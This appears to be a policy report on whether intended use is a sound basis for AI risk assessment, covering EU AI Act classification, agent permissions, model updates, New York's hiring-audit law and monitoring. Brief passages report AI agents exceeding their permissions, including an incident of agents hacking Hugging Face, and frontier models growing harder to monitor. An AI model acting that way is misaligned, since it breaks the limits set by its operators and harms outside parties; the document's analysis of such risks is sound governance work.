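Suppose a form has 40 questions, and a project owner takes six minutes to answer each one but two minutes to check a drafted answer. Checking drafts instead saves the owner two hours and 40 minutes. If four of the drafts are wrong and the owner catches half of them, two errors remain. One of these could be a wrong "no" to the question of whether outsiders can send input to the system, which would remove IBM's warning about prompt injection. The owner might have made as many mistakes without the drafts, so using them isn't necessarily worse.

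None of these studies settles the question, but a company could test it with little effort by planting a few known errors in drafted forms and counting how many its staff correct. It could also have staff answer the most important questions before they see the draft, then compare the two. Answering first uses up some of the time the draft saves, so it makes most sense for questions whose answers could remove a warning or let a project skip a review.

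## Where intended use is a poor guide to risk

The case for organising an assessment by intended use rests on four premises:

1. The risk depends on the use.
2. Someone can state the use in advance.
3. The person answering the questions knows the use and reports it fairly.
4. Other checks catch the risks that stay the same whatever the use.

If all four premises hold, reviewers can use a questionnaire about intended use to identify the right risks without asking many unnecessary questions. The EU's AI Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, so it relies on similar premises, and arguments about the Act also apply to questionnaires.

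### Same tool, different risks

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German AI startups, gives good evidence that risk depends on use. In its examples, a tool that analyses documents might be high-risk under the AI Act in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. Software that predicts when machinery will need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk on a wind turbine. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk until someone adds data about individual employees.

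The main objection to judging risk by intended use is that many risks come from the model itself. Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, call these *embedded* risks, and call those that come from an organisation's own choices about prompts, permissions and checks *enacted* risks. A model that invents facts will do so in both marketing and personnel work. Piorkowski and colleagues reply that even an inherent risk "must be interpreted within the context of that use". This is a good answer when the question is how much an error matters to the people involved in the use, but a poor one when the harm falls on somebody with no connection to it.

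A stated use can also leave out the detail that most affects risk. Two employers may both write "ranking job applicants", although recruiters at one read every CV and recruiters at the other read only the top 20. Both employers will get the same result unless the form also covers context, such as how many CVs recruiters read.

### A general assistant for all staff

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition is easy to apply to a tool with one job, but much harder with a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, which employees use for whatever they need. IBM's *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* (2025) treats a vague description of the use as a risk in itself, because it makes other risks hard to identify.

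Suppose a company gives an assistant to 2,000 employees and describes the use as "office productivity", and a hiring manager asks it to draft a job description. Van der Meulen and colleagues use this task to illustrate several risks. The model may have learned outdated hiring practices and biased wording, it may invent a qualification, and good candidates may not apply if the requirements look unrealistic.

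The request may also change the company's legal position. According to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, the European Commission's draft guidelines interpret "recruitment or selection" to include systems that generate job descriptions. Someone filling in a form about office productivity would probably not think of that. Such requests can also be common across a whole company. If each employee makes ten requests a day and one in a thousand concerns recruitment, the company makes 20 recruitment requests every working day.

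The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put much of the responsibility on the provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat it as high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. A customer who puts a general tool to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

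This approach makes it harder for providers to profit from uses they officially disclaim. But it doesn't help the company decide which uses need attention, because the high-risk label applies to every use of the assistant, even writing a poem for a colleague's leaving card.

A defender of use-based assessment can answer that the company should narrow the use. It could approve a list of uses, such as summarising meetings and drafting letters, assess each one and forbid the rest. Some organisations that van der Meulen and colleagues interviewed have a simpler rule that employees may use generative AI only if they have the expertise to challenge its output. Either rule is sensible, but the company still has to check whether its staff follow it.

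### An agent that chooses its own steps

An agent's goal is usually easier to state than the steps it will take to reach it. In another version of the hiring example, van der Meulen and colleagues describe an agent that collects requirements from similar jobs, checks salary data and posts the advertisement on several sites without human intervention. They warn of "autonomy creep", where an organisation delegates one small task after another without reconsidering who oversees the agent.

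Permissions make intended use an even poorer guide to risk, because access granted for one task may be available for another. A manager who approves an agent's ten tools one at a time does not review the 45 possible pairs. Reading salary records and posting on public websites may each be acceptable, but an agent that can do both could publish what the staff earn.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the AI Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw", because agents reach goals in ways nobody programmed. The best reply is in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which argues that whether an agent is high-risk depends on the field where it is used, so its provider should ask what customers will use it for and which other uses are foreseeable. An agent that shortlists applicants is doing recruitment, whatever steps it takes. A company also cannot escape the high-risk category by dividing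 the work among several agents. DLA Piper notes that, under the draft guidelines, the assessment must consider whether the combined system shapes the decision, even if each part looks minor.

The reply settles how to classify the agent, provided that authorities can look at how people actually use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes whether they can as unsettled, though it calls the draft guidelines a welcome clarification. A buyer also needs to know what could go wrong while the agent carries out its task. An agent looking for the best candidate might search applicants' social media accounts, and nobody would discover this by asking about its purpose. It would be more useful to ask what data the agent can reach, what it can change and which of its actions are irreversible, much as the OCC's framework encourages bank examiners to do.

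Even these questions depend on the agent staying within its permissions. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that incidents such as rogue OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face are likely to recur. A reasonable description of the agents' intended use would not have included breaking into another company.

### A model that changes after approval

A company can describe its intended use of a model accurately and still have an out-of-date risk assessment. Suppose a bank approves a system that summarises customers' complaints, and three months later the developer replaces the underlying model. The bank's answers about the purpose, the users and the people affected are still correct, but it measured the error rate of the old model.

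According to van der Meulen and colleagues, vendors sometimes make significant updates without adequate notice. One executive told them that a model provider bars its employees from showing customers a presentation more than 48 hours old, because it would be out of date. The pace of updates has hardly slowed since those interviews, which took place in the first half of 2025. In 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 within two months of GLM-5.2, so a company that reviewed its models once a year could miss several versions.

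This is arguably a fault in the assessment of the model, which IBM's design keeps separate from the assessment of the use. The separation saves work because many projects rely on the same findings about a model, but those findings can all go out of date at once. If 25 projects depend on one model, a single unannounced update casts doubt on all 25 approvals. Each approval should therefore record the exact version of the model, and the contract should require notice before the version changes.

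The bank can retest the system after an update, but a small test may miss a rise in errors. Suppose the old model made a serious error in 2 per cent of summaries and the new one does so in 4 per cent. In a random sample of 100 summaries, the new model would make two errors or fewer about 23 per cent of the time, so the bank could conclude that nothing had changed. The bank would need about 1,100 summaries from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the old version is still available, the bank could save effort by giving both versions the same complaints and checking only the cases where their summaries differ.

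### How clear the categories are

Even an impartial expert may not know how to classify a use. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, classified 106 systems from a public library of examples covering ten business functions. Using drafts of the AI Act, it considered whether each system counted as AI, and whether the law applied to it, prohibited it or treated it as high-risk.

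| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All ten functions | 19 (18%) | 42 (40%) | 44 (42%) |

The remaining system was possibly prohibited. Depending on how the unclear cases were classified, the high-risk share could have been between 18 and 58 per cent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

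Much of the uncertainty came from the law's wording. It was unclear, for example, when recommending work to someone became "task allocation", or whether a bank that has to look for money laundering was acting on behalf of the police. A clearer description of the use would not have resolved either question.

The study doesn't show how companies classify their own systems, because appliedAI classified them. It also used draft rules. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* adds that the systems are mainly industrial, that some of the unclear results came from descriptions that lacked detail, and that the analysis didn't account for an exemption in the final law for systems with little influence on decisions.

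The institute's newer study covers 628 startups and 2,451 uses. A language model classified the uses from public descriptions, then people reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 startups (11 per cent). Of the other 559, 25 per cent had at least one high-risk use, 26 per cent faced only duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and 48 per cent were low-risk. The 11 per cent is not comparable with the larger unclear share in 2023, which counted systems rather than companies.

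The appliedAI Institute for Europe's figures don't show that the Commission underestimated the share of high-risk AI, as the institute concludes. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any of its uses was, and the startups had about four uses each. If 7 per cent of uses were high-risk and they were spread randomly, about 25 per cent of companies with four uses would have at least one. A company's uses tend to be similar, so the true share of uses is probably higher than 7 per cent, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

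The institute has better support for its other conclusion. It doubts the AI Act's assumption that each use has one intended purpose, because many startups sell the same product in several sectors.

### What employers did in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is evidence of what happens when organisations judge their own uses and admitting to a risky one is expensive. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets any of these conditions.

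*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent). Each of the others may not have used such a tool, may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs, or may have completed an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers could not calculate how many employers had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance".

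Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups, so if it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in the United States. The high ratios may mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a bad result could help someone sue. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more, so an employer might find it cheaper not to publish.

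The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

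New York City agencies also report their own AI tools. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city still has no complete inventory of those tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. The city recorded more algorithmic tools in March 2026 than ever before, which could reflect greater use, better reporting or both.

A project owner completing an internal questionnaire and an employer worried about a lawsuit can both avoid work by describing a use as minor, though the project owner faces less pressure. A reviewer who sees only the projects labelled risky will miss any risky ones labelled minor. A company could require a written reason for every low-risk rating and check a random sample of those ratings.

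Under EU law, a provider may claim an exemption from the high-risk rules if its system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without influencing them, or prepares for a human assessment. The system also must not materially influence the decision. DLA Piper explains that the provider must document its reasoning and register the exempt system, and that systems that profile people can't qualify. But a provider that says its system doesn't belong to a listed field, such as recruitment, isn't claiming an exemption and so has none to register.

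### The EU timetable

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) give the dates as amended this year.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |
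| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, including older ones |

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore have another year to classify their uses, but little settled guidance on how to do it.

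Orrick explains that the rules will cover listed high-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems for public authorities are the exception. This gives companies an incentive to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. If a system is built on someone else's model, whether the rules cover it may depend on whether replacing that model counts as a substantial modification.

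### Risks outside the declared use

A project owner cannot take responsibility for what others do with the same model in other projects, so EU law places some duties on developers, whatever their customers intend. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

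It is therefore reasonable to assume that other checks will catch such risks when the capabilities are severe, although this depends on developers' safety frameworks, which have gaps. The assumption is also limited for buyers, because risk depends on what the model can access. A model's skill at finding software flaws is a small concern in a chatbot that can only quote opening times, but a serious one in an agent that can log in to the company's servers. Judging the danger requires both the developer's knowledge of the skill and the company's knowledge of the access.

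Intended use is the weakest guide to risk for effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which Piorkowski and colleagues left out of their questionnaires. Leaving them out is reasonable for a first design, but effects on jobs often depend on the use. A translation tool may replace translators, while a tool that checks their spelling probably won't. A questionnaire about the use could at least include a question about whose work will change.

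A form about one project would miss effects that build up across many. Suppose a company approves 40 AI projects and each saves half of one person's working time. Every project owner could truthfully answer that no one will lose their job, yet together the projects would save the work of 20 people. Similarly, one team's requests may use too little energy to be worth recording, while the company's total is substantial. Someone other than the individual project owners has to add up these effects.

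In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for Partnership on AI, Tanjaya and Pratt recommend that organisations share indicators of how models affect work and the environment after release. They also identify obstacles, including a lack of common standards and weak incentives. Models that anyone can download are a particular problem, because no single company sees all the ways people use them. For now, a buyer that cares about these effects will probably have to measure the effects of its own use.

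### Common questions, reassessment and monitoring

One remedy is to ask a few questions about every use, however harmless it looks. They could cover what data and tools the system can reach, whether it might harm people who don't use it, what else people might use it for, whose work will change, how much computing power it will need and what would make the company stop using it. Asking about tools, for example, would reveal that an agent described as an office assistant can send payments.

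The extra work is modest if the list stays short. In the earlier calculation for IBM's design, a company with 25 uses and four models needed 316 answers. Asking six common questions about each use would add 150 answers, for a total of 466, well below the 1,300 needed to repeat every question for every pairing of use and model. But the project owner would still provide the answers, and may not know them or may prefer not to say.

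Another remedy is to repeat the assessment when something changes. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that they will also have to update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

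Autonomy creep is hard to notice because it happens in small steps, none of which may seem important enough to report. Clear triggers for reassessment would help, such as a new model version, a new tool, a new group of people affected or a fixed date. But if every new version triggered a full reassessment, a company with 25 uses of a model that changes every two months would have to complete 150 a year. It would be more practical to rerun the tests after every update and repeat the questionnaire only if the results get worse or the update adds new abilities.

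Monitoring can find uses that nobody declared. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend keeping an inventory of all generative AI tools, naming someone responsible for each, and logging prompts, outputs and human interventions. In the company with 2,000 employees, a reviewer who read 200 random requests a day would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a recruitment request on any given day, and a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one over 20 working days. Such a request would show the company that its description of the use was wrong.

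But the reviewer would have read only about four of the month's 400 recruitment requests. Searching the logs for words such as "applicant" would find more, but would mean inspecting more of what employees write. Monitoring also finds problems only after they have started, which may be too late if an agent can act within seconds. The company also can't assume that it will understand what an agent is doing. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.
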